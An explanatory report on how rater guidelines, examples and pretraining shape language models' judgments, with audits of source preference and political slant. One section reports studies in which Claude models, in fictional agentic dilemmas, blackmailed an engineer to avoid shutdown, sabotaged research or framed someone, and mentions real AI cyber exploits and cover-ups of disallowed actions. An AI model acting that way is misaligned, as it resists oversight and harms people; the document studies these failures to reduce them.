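Nobody outside xAI can retrain Grok with its tutors' work left out, so the tutors' influence on its answers remains unmeasured. Researchers have run controlled experiments on other systems, but most of these cover only part of the process by which a guideline affects a model's answer. The experiments on human labels date from 2021 to 2024 and used models much smaller than today's, so their findings about people probably still apply better than their findings about models.

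### Examples that raters copy

Guidelines usually include sample answers, and raters may copy more from them than the company intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers had written for testing language models. The workers' instructions contained about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the workers' questions. In the Quoref dataset, 36% of the examples used wording such as "What is the name", compared with 59% of the workers' questions.

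To check whether a pattern was common simply because it suited the task, the researchers asked ten people to write questions with and without examples in the instructions. When the task was to ask about an event's duration, 68% of the questions written with examples used "how long", compared with 38% of those written without. On a second task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions written with examples and 8% of those written without. The sample is very small, but the effect is large in both tasks and matches the results from the full datasets.

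The copying also affected models. When Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's T5 only on questions that followed the pattern, both did worse on questions that did not. Across the six datasets they tried with both sizes, the average gap was 8.6 points out of 100 for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger. Training on all the questions reduced the gaps to 5.2 and 1.5. Today's models are far larger and may hardly be affected by this kind of repetition.

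These patterns were only in wording. The experiment did not test whether raters also copy opinions from examples, though it seems likely that they would. A tutor at xAI who read that a blunt answer about racism was "a hard yes" could learn to reward bluntness, or a particular view of racism, on questions that the principles do not mention. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of examples. That would help if the copying is accidental, but a company that wants its raters to imitate a particular answer has no reason to do it.

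### How far a guideline replaces a rater's own view

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether written rules can make people set aside their own opinions. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group went by their personal feelings. The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with only a short definition and the other with detailed guidelines.

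| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of the kappa measure for groups of raters, so 0 again means agreement no better than chance. The first group's agreement was 73.9%, but its kappa implies that people labelling at random, at the same overall rates, would have agreed about 67% of the time.

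People given a short definition disagreed about as much as people asked for their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues concluded that raters with little instruction tend to apply their own views. Short principles such as xAI's ten, or an instruction to be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", may leave much of the decision to the rater. Detailed guidelines can replace the rater's judgment with the company's.

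High agreement doesn't make the labels right, since the third group could have agreed just as often if the guidelines had defined hate speech badly. Röttger and colleagues still see an advantage in detailed rules, because they state the belief that raters have to apply, so other people can read and challenge it. But if a company keeps its detailed guidelines secret, raters still apply its belief consistently while outsiders can't read or challenge it.

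Even inside a company, it can be hard to tell which rule produced a label, because raters normally do not record which guideline they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out this problem and proposes recording the relevant guidelines alongside each label. If OpenAI did this and later decided that its rule on warmth had encouraged flattery, it could remove the labels that depended on that rule and keep the others.

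### Asking about a feature or about a broken rule

Small differences in the question can matter as much as the length of the guidelines. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes, each banning three features. The codes covered dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. The meal code, for example, banned food high in sugar.

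The researchers then collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. Some were not shown the code and said whether each of the three features was present. If they said yes to any, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Others read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it, then marked the features that justified their judgment. Twenty people labelled each item under each method.

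People found fewer violations when they knew they were judging whether a rule was violated, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For meals, the two methods gave significantly different results on 38% of the images, and on 63% of the images where people disagreed most about the features.

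The researchers told another group about the office setting without asking them to judge violations, to test whether people who saw the code had a better idea of what "high skin exposure" meant there. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts. In MIT's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, Balagopalan suggests that people are more lenient when they judge whether someone has broken a rule, but says the team did not test why the gap arises.

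Some of this gap could come from errors adding up across questions. Someone who wrongly says yes to 5% of questions about absent features has three chances to make that mistake on each item, so they would wrongly produce a violation for 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of harmless items. People who judged violations directly also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which counts against this explanation. But they marked those features as reasons for a verdict they had already given, so the two counts are hard to compare.

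Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. In all four settings, the models trained on labels about features predicted more violations than human judges found. The loss of accuracy was comparable to or greater than that from common problems such as noisy labels or a smaller dataset. This is unusually direct evidence that wording changes a model's judgments, because only the questions and the resulting labels differed.

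Companies face the same choice when they write rating forms. Google's raters, for example, flagged "preachy" answers. Asking them "Does this answer contain moral advice?" might produce more flags than asking "Does this answer break our rule against preaching?", and training on the extra flags could lead a model to drop more warnings. Rubrics resemble the stricter method because they split a judgment into criteria and combine the results by formula. However, the experiment tested judgments about dress codes and dogs, not chatbot answers.

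### Truthfulness labels and a political lean

Labels can also change a model's judgments on subjects they hardly mention. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements high and false ones low. They used four training sets: science questions, facts about entities in Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 basic truths and falsehoods that language models had written. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each set.

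To test for political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference labels also leaned left.

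The lean depended heavily on the topic. In the researchers' regression, the truth-trained models scored right-leaning statements about 0.23 lower than left-leaning ones on labor unions and 0.07 lower on climate change, but 0.15 higher on the death penalty and slightly higher on taxation. A test on a single topic could therefore have made the models look left-wing or right-wing.

Fulay and colleagues found little political content in the labeled data that might explain the lean. About 2% of the questions on misconceptions were political, as was less than 1% of the other data. They removed this material before training, and the lean remained. They also checked whether the true statements shared stylistic features with left-leaning ones, such as fewer negations. A simple model that used only short sequences of words reproduced the lean on the 4,000 generated statements but not clearly on the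 other three datasets.

All 12 combinations still shared Pythia's pretraining text and the test statements, and either could explain the lean. During pretraining, a model might learn that scientific writing and left-leaning statements about energy often use similar arguments. Training it to reward scientific facts could then raise its scores for those statements too. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have written more careful or accurate statements for the left, in which case the reward models were responding to quality. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements can carry the biases of the model that wrote them.

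Some of the lean may also be correct. If evidence better supports the left-leaning statement about climate change, a truthful reward model should prefer it. Accuracy can't easily explain a preference about labor unions, where many disagreements concern values. Repeating the experiment with base models trained on different text, and with test statements written by people from both parties, would help separate these explanations.

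This result suggests that a company could tell raters only to prefer true answers, remove every political question, and still shift a model's political leaning. Replacing raters it believed were biased might not change that leaning. However, Fulay and colleagues studied only reward models, so they did not show that a chatbot trained with one would express the same views.

### Training on reasons instead of cases

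More recent work at Anthropic tests written principles on full chatbots, using language models instead of human raters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude works as an agent with access to a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some versions of Claude threatened to expose him.

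The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved properly. This lowered its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an extra instruction in the prompt. One version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within society's rules. They deleted the instruction before training, so Claude learned only from the responses, which now discussed ethics instead of ignoring the temptation. After this training, the average rate of misconduct fell to about 3%.

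| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with proper behaviour | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A larger set of these, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users on their own dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The deleted instruction works much like a rater guideline, because it shapes the demonstrations without appearing in the training data. Both sets used the same kind of dilemmas and showed the assistant behaving properly, yet the written instruction made a large difference. Some of the comparisons were repeated with 8,000 conversations in every set and gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

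The advice data resembled the test less. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice, so Claude has nothing to gain by breaking a rule. A model drafted each response, then revised it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Leaving out this revision raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%. This doesn't show how much the constitution's text contributed, because a second draft might improve a response whatever document the model consulted, and Kutasov and colleagues did not try revising with a different constitution.

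Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best in an older version of those audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a company that checks its raters' work with questions like the guideline's examples could believe it had fixed a problem in general when it had fixed it only for those questions.

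In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behaved well, before training it on ordinary chats. Although the stories did not concern blackmail, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% when the collection was large enough. The benefit of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

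Documents taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer conversations containing the same information. Slocum and colleagues had found the same when implanting false facts, such as a wrong baking temperature. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents during pretraining, and learns from chats how to use those facts. A chat that states an unfamiliar fact might teach the model that the fact is true, or that assistants make things up when users ask about that subject. If so, a rater's demonstration is a poor way to teach a new fact, but it may be a good way to teach a model when to mention a fact it already knows.

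The training still did not produce a consistent set of beliefs. Models gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. The definition of model belief used here requires consistency across wordings, so a model can learn its specification well without fully believing it.

### Training that stays narrow

Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also listed recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits aimed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*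 to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, so those methods had not made Claude reliable in every context.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and highlighted those that worked best, while Lindsey described what usually happens. Kutasov and colleagues also reported failures, including the 10,000 dilemmas that barely helped. They attributed Claude 4's misconduct mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all the relevant data was ordinary chats, which had been enough when people mostly used Claude for chatting but did not prepare it to act as an agent with tools.

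That gap matters for guidelines because most of the raters described so far judge answers in conversations. If they consistently reward vaccine answers that follow the health agency's advice, the model may give the same advice in chats but depart from that advice when a user asks it to plan a clinic's budget or write code that sorts medical articles. A test made up of vaccine questions would not detect the difference.

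Other evidence suggests that better training methods can generalize more widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems had public benchmarks, which gave the agents a clear score to improve. A guideline on a disputed political question has no such score, because people disagree about the right answer.

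OpenAI notes that recent research has found that models that learn narrow misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become more broadly misaligned. A mistake in a guideline may therefore affect a model's behaviour on other subjects, even if many intended improvements do not.

### How much pretraining has already decided

Pretraining may limit what raters can change in a model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with more than 30 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment also found in people. They took models with different pretraining and swapped the instruction data used in their later training. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only the instruction data. Repeating the training with different random seeds changed the results somewhat, but pretraining remained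 the main influence.

This is strong evidence about those biases but weaker evidence about rater guidelines. General instruction data is rarely designed to correct cognitive biases, so it isn't surprising that they survive training. Guidelines usually target something specific, such as whether a model should recommend a dose or describe both sides of the abortion debate.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining wherever later training gives it too little guidance. In their dilemmas, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and to behave as AI characters often do in science fiction. When they renamed the assistant in one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often, perhaps because it no longer connected the role with its training as Claude.

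Training on stories about well-behaved AIs then improved the model's conduct without any new instructions about blackmail. In that case, a weakness from pretraining was reduced by more text of the same kind. Preference labels may be less effective because they have little effect on answers that the model almost never produces.

The same view fits the reward models that leaned left after being trained on labels that favored true statements. Their pretraining may have determined which political statements seemed similar to true ones. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that base models tended to lean right and moved left after fine-tuning, which suggests that pretraining alone does not fix political lean. More plausibly, pretraining determines which beliefs tend to go together, and later training can shift a whole group of them by rewarding one.

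This would make the effects of a guideline hard to predict from its text. A rule that rewards citations to health agencies could also make a model more deferential to central banks if people in its pretraining data who trusted one usually trusted the other. The company writing the rule could test whether this happens before applying it to millions of conversations.

### An experiment on the guideline alone

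None of the experiments described here gives human raters different guidelines or source lists, keeps everything else the same, and then compares what the resulting chatbots assert. Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question they asked human labellers, but trained simple classifiers rather than chatbots. Kutasov and colleagues changed the written instruction and trained a chatbot, but a language model wrote the responses, and the study measured conduct rather than factual belief.

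Comparing a company's successive models cannot isolate the effect of one part of their training. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations and placed the values Claude expressed on four scales, one of which might run from emotional warmth to rigour. Anthropic hopes the method may eventually link differences between models to differences in their training. For now, each model differs from the last in its character training and in many other ways, so a shift towards warmth could have several causes.

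A direct experiment would use one base model and one set of questions, including many on which reputable sources disagree. Researchers would randomly assign raters to different instructions. One group might follow the rule about official health bodies, a second might judge the evidence for themselves, and a third might use Surge's list of permitted and banned sites. Each group would write demonstrations and compare the same pairs of answers. The researchers would then train a separate copy of the base model on each group's work, using the same settings.

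Researchers could also train some models on demonstrations from one group of raters and preference labels from another. If the source list changed a model's claims only through the demonstrations, for example, a company could keep the labels and rewrite the demonstrations to remove the effect.

Another group should receive rules unrelated to the subject. Birardi proposed a similar control in a forum comment on character training, using a "neutral constitution" of statements such as "I respond to questions when asked." If a model trained under neutral rules changed as much as one trained under the health rule, training itself would explain the change better than the rule's content.

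Each instruction would need several training runs, because two models can differ by chance even when they learn from the same data. Suppose researchers measure how often each model sides with the health agency when sources conflict. If the results of individual runs have a standard deviation of s, and each of two instructions has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

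standard error = s × √(2 / n)

With s = 3 percentage points and n = 5, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. A 2-point difference between the models could easily be chance, while a 6-point difference would be more than three standard errors. Each run should use the work of different raters, so that s reflects differences between raters as well as randomness in training.

The final tests would have to go beyond the questions the raters saw. Researchers could change the wording, ask about subjects the guideline doesn't mention, and give the models practical tasks such as writing a leaflet for patients. They should score citations and claims separately, since Surge's list might change which sources a model cites without changing what it claims.

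This would not be especially expensive for a company. WebGPT's raters needed about ten minutes for each comparison, so 10,000 comparisons under each of three instructions would take about 5,000 hours, plus time for demonstrations. OpenAI already has thousands of raters. Because companies keep changing their guidelines, they could also run a cheaper comparison between models trained on labels from before and after a revision. But the questions and answers shown to raters often change over the same period, so this would not isolate the guideline's effect.

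## Audits that infer hidden rules from data and behaviour

No company has published an experiment of that kind, so outsiders have to infer hidden rules by testing a finished model for habits that such rules might have produced, or by searching a set of preference labels for the rules that best explain them. These audits have found strong patterns that no developer had announced, such as a consistent preference for some news outlets over others. It is much harder to show that a pattern began as a written instruction, because pretraining, the raters' own tastes and even the choice of test questions can produce the same pattern.

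### How an outlet's name changes a model's choice

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers for source preferences. All were small models from 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

For the main test on news, the researchers had a ChatGPT model write 25 pairs of short articles, with each pair covering the same event in different words. One event was a Macklemore concert in Chicago that ended early because of rain. The researchers then put an outlet's name on each article and asked a model, acting as a news editor, which one it would rather publish based on journalistic standards. They used 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right of American politics. They compared every outlet with every other equally often and controlled for the order of the articles.

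An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it won:

preference percentage = 100 × comparisons won / comparisons entered

If names made no difference, every outlet would win about half the time. The standard deviation of the win percentages therefore measures how much names affect a model's choices. For 60 outlets, the maximum is about 29 percentage points, reached when a model always follows one fixed ranking.

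| Model | Spread when asked to rank outlets | Spread when choosing between matched articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |

When asked directly which of two outlets had higher standards, most models answered almost as if they had a fixed ranking. They were less consistent when given articles to read, though a spread of around 20 is still large. Models generally showed stronger preferences between news outlets than between academic journals or online shops.

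The gap between the two columns suggests that questionnaires can mislead auditors. Mistral Nemo ranked outlets as firmly as GPT-4.1 Mini, but the outlets' names affected its choice of articles much less. How well a model's stated ranking matched its choices also varied widely between models and subjects. In one test, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing articles. Khan and colleagues conclude that an audit has to resemble the way people will use the model.

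Some of these preferences are sensible. Models picked a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. Others look like mistakes. GPT-4.1 Nano chose articles labelled "Associated Press Fact Check" 80% of the time, but only 53% when the label was the same organisation's handle on X. Someone could exploit such a model by inventing a handle that looks more like a trusted name than the real one does.

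### Swapping the labels on real articles

The researchers also used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model read three articles, one from each group, and chose one to publish. The model saw the outlets' names in one condition and no names in another. In three more conditions, the researchers swapped the names, so an article from a right-leaning outlet might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

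Outlet names substantially affected which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they would choose an article written from the right if it carried the name of one of those outlets. An auditor who only counted the articles chosen under their real outlet names could therefore have mistaken some distrust of conservative outlets for dislike of conservative arguments. The smallest models, which had shown weaker preferences in the first test, chose more evenly.

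A sixth condition told the model not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources and to focus on the article's quality. This did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. The instruction may have failed because a model that has learned that an outlet is careful can favour it and describe the choice as a judgment of quality rather than a preconception.

Prompts worked better when they set a goal for the model. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. Khan and colleagues consider the results consistent, because the price prompt was an instruction to follow a preference, while the earlier prompt was an instruction to ignore one. This suggests that a company that discovers an unwanted source preference may not be able to remove it just by adding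 a line to the system prompt.

It is debatable whether the preference needs to be removed, and the researchers take no position. An outlet's record is evidence about whether its reporting is true, so a careful reader who can't check a story has reason to trust Reuters over an unknown website, even if the two texts are equivalent. But the prompt defined a good article as well written, informative and unbiased, and changing the outlet's name does not make the same text better written. The preference is therefore easier to defend when a model is deciding what to believe than when it is judging the writing.

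### Where the preferences might come from

The two Llama-based models in the table share a base model but had very different preferences, which suggests that later training affects those preferences. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, while DeepSeek trained the same base model on reasoning produced by its own larger model, R1. The same names produced a spread of 19.0 in Meta's version and 4.1 in DeepSeek's. For a set of American, European and Chinese outlets, the spreads were 14.6 and 0.6.

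Both models had the same pretraining, so something in their later training must explain the difference. Raters' guidelines could therefore plausibly shape source preferences too. However, DeepSeek's version learned from another model's reasoning, and the experiment did not separate the raters' work from the rest of Meta's post-training. Khan and colleagues say they did not explore the causes and do not know whether the preferences arose during pretraining or after it.

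They checked whether the models' rankings simply reflected how often an outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards". They counted such documents in ten large collections of pretraining text, and the counts did not match the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. This rules out frequency alone as the explanation, but the rankings could still come from pretraining, because a document can mention an outlet's standards in order to criticise them.

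An earlier audit suggests that shared text influences models' ratings. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, later revised to cover newer models, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 news websites from 0 to 1, given only their web addresses. For the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and human experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

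If each company's guidelines had been the main influence, the models would probably differ more between companies. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they learned from largely the same descriptions of news outlets. Shared contractors could also contribute to the agreement, since Surge AI has worked for both Google and OpenAI, but there is no evidence that the instructions for the two companies matched.

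Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones tended to rate them anyway.

Yang and Menczer measured political lean by subtracting the experts' rating from the model's for 2,683 sites with a known partisan audience. Seven of the nine models significantly favoured left-leaning sites. Telling a model it was a Republican reversed the lean, and telling it it was an Independent mostly reduced it. That fits the Amazon result, because a role gives the model a viewpoint to adopt.

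The subtraction assumes that the experts are right. If they were too generous to conservative sites, an accurate model would appear to lean left, and if they were too harsh, the models' true lean would be larger than it looks. One response is to compare models against more than one benchmark. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with experts' ratings and with the surveyed opinions of different political groups.

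### Turning preference labels back into rules

An auditor with access to the raters' labels can look for rules more directly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the method Anthropic used to train models from written principles. They start with the labels and search for a short list of principles that would allow a language model to reproduce them. The procedure has five steps:

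1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one the rater chose, and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one rule, chosen at random, from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the comparisons, and the program counts how often the rule points to the answer the rater chose.
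5. The program discards rules that don't help and keeps those that get the most comparisons right, after subtracting the ones they get wrong.

The researchers first tried this on labels they had made from known rules. One set of 30 comparisons followed three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The recovered rules often closely matched the originals. A model that followed the recovered rules reproduced the labels better than one told simply to pick the best answer.

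They then took human labels from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed them all, to test whether the method could recover preferences that differ from a language model's own. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels by default and 66% when given the recovered rules. The researchers had extracted the rules from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others, so the improvement did not come from simply storing the answers in the rules. GPT-3.5, given the same rules, did no better than chance. An auditor who uses a weak model for the fourth step could therefore reject the right rule because the model cannot follow it.

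On ordinary human data, the method found that people chose "overly lengthy" answers slightly more than half the time. When one answer stressed neutrality over information, raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on values and controversial topics, chose it 58% of the time, compared with 41% for users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models.

By default, the program drops any rule that applies to less than 10% of the comparisons. This keeps the list general, but it could hide the instructions an auditor is looking for. A ban on one website or a rule about abortion might decide every comparison it applies to, but apply to only 1% of the total.

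A rule can also fit the labels even if the raters didn't use it. If answers that cite official health bodies are usually formal, "prefer formal answers" might reproduce the labels as well as the real guideline does. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists of rules may explain the same data equally well and that their method cannot show which one the raters used. To tell these two rules apart, an auditor would need comparisons in which only the informal answer cites an official health body.

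### What a dataset can and cannot show

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyse the answers first and use the labels only at the end. They convert each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other to represent how the answers differ. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences using 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair.

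Next, a language model describes a feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model tests the description by applying it to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the results match its actual strength more closely than chance would be likely to produce.

Only then do they ask which features predict the raters' choices, using this formula:

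P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature in answer A compared with answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The data determine the constants α, β and γ. A positive β means that raters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows how much some features changed an answer's chance of winning.

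| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Chatbot Arena, now LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 |

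The first row looks like the result of a guideline against hedging, but Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful. A recovered rule may describe a habit that raters share without having been told to adopt it.

The last row is even easier to misread. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that the losing answers brought up sustainability where it didn't belong. One user who asked for help building a website was told to consider its environmental impact. About three-quarters of the people who labelled that dataset placed themselves on the left or in the centre, but an auditor who found the same pattern in a company's private data might suspect an instruction like xAI's warning about climate "activism". A reward model could also learn from these labels to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

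The difference between what a dataset can measure and what its raters prefer matters most for source lists. If neither answer in any pair cites Reuters, an auditor cannot tell from the labels whether raters would have marked Reuters down. A company could ban a site without leaving any trace in the labels by removing it from every answer before raters saw them. Demonstrations are even harder to audit this way because they contain no rejected answer to compare. The auditor would have to notice which sites are missing, perhaps by comparing the sites cited with those that similar writers use when no list restricts them.

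How a company generates answers can also change the rules an auditor recovers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction about starting conversations on values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and those answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for answers with diverse values, which differed more in content. An auditor could easily mistake this difference in answers for a difference in guidelines.

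Movva and colleagues checked their features in several ways. The features scored 0.672 at predicting raters' choices, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. In the Anthropic data, however, their improvement over chance was only 30% of the reward model's. Some Community Alignment raters had written down their reasons, which the method did not use. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, at least one active feature matched the stated reason, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 important features helpful for understanding what people preferred.

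When each method was allowed ten features on each of five datasets, 43 of this method's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 for the older *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The older method also missed Arena users' dislike of refusals, but its rules were broader, and the two methods partly complemented each other.

In one experiment, the researchers tested for causation by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 Arena comparisons in which users had most clearly rejected a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe answer in 8.9% of a standard set of tests. With 1,000 labels reversed, this rose to 46.2%, with no loss on other abilities. This shows that the labels affect a reward model's judgment, but not why the users chose as they did.

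Neither method is well suited to finding rules about facts. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their representation of meaning probably does not capture whether an answer is correct. If a guideline required raters to prefer one health agency's recommended dose over another's, the method might detect that the preferred answers named that agency but not that they recommended a different dose.

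### Patterns caused by working conditions

Raters may also share a bias because they are tired or distressed. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained strain may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, a model could learn to validate distressed users even without a guideline requiring it.

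Such an effect would not disappear in a large dataset. If f is the share of labels that raters produce under strain, and δ is the change that strain makes to the probability of choosing the comforting answer, the overall probability moves by f × δ, however many labels there are. In one of their illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, which moves an even split to 53%. RLHF could then amplify the shift, as it could the habits of raters who secretly use chatbots.

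These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have recovered no such bias so far, and their pilot study is only a plan. It would put 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version at each stage of training. The study would first test whether measures such as the ratio of validation to practical advice are reliable. They stress that even a clear result would not show that strain was the cause, because the data and training methods also change between versions.

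The proposal is more useful as a list of the records an auditor would need. With raters' identities and timestamps, an auditor could check whether each person's choices drift gradually during a work shift, which would suggest fatigue. With the dates of guideline changes, the auditor could also check whether many raters' choices changed suddenly on the day a new guideline took effect, which would suggest they were following an instruction. Public datasets rarely include all of these records.

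The paper also identifies a weakness in how companies test reward models. Companies often check whether a reward model's output matches labels it was not trained on. If the same strained raters produced those labels, the model will pass because it has learned their bias.

### How companies test for political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic have far better access to their own models than outsiders do, and each published a test of political slant in late 2025. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes OpenAI's test, which used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from several political positions and with varying degrees of emotion. A model graded the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors,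 and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. The second figure doesn't measure how often political answers are biased, since most ChatGPT questions have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. The two Claude models tested were even-handed in about 95% of pairs, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic published the prompts and the grading method, so others can repeat the test or change its rules.

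The main objection is that the tester decides what neutrality means. OpenAI derived its five faults from principles that it also uses to shape its models, and Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing views fairly. A high score therefore shows that a company has achieved its own aim, which a critic may not share. If a user asks for the case that vaccines cause autism and then for the case that they do not, equally thorough and enthusiastic answers would be symmetrical but would misrepresent the evidence. A test that rewards symmetry has to leave such topics out, and someone has to decide which ones.

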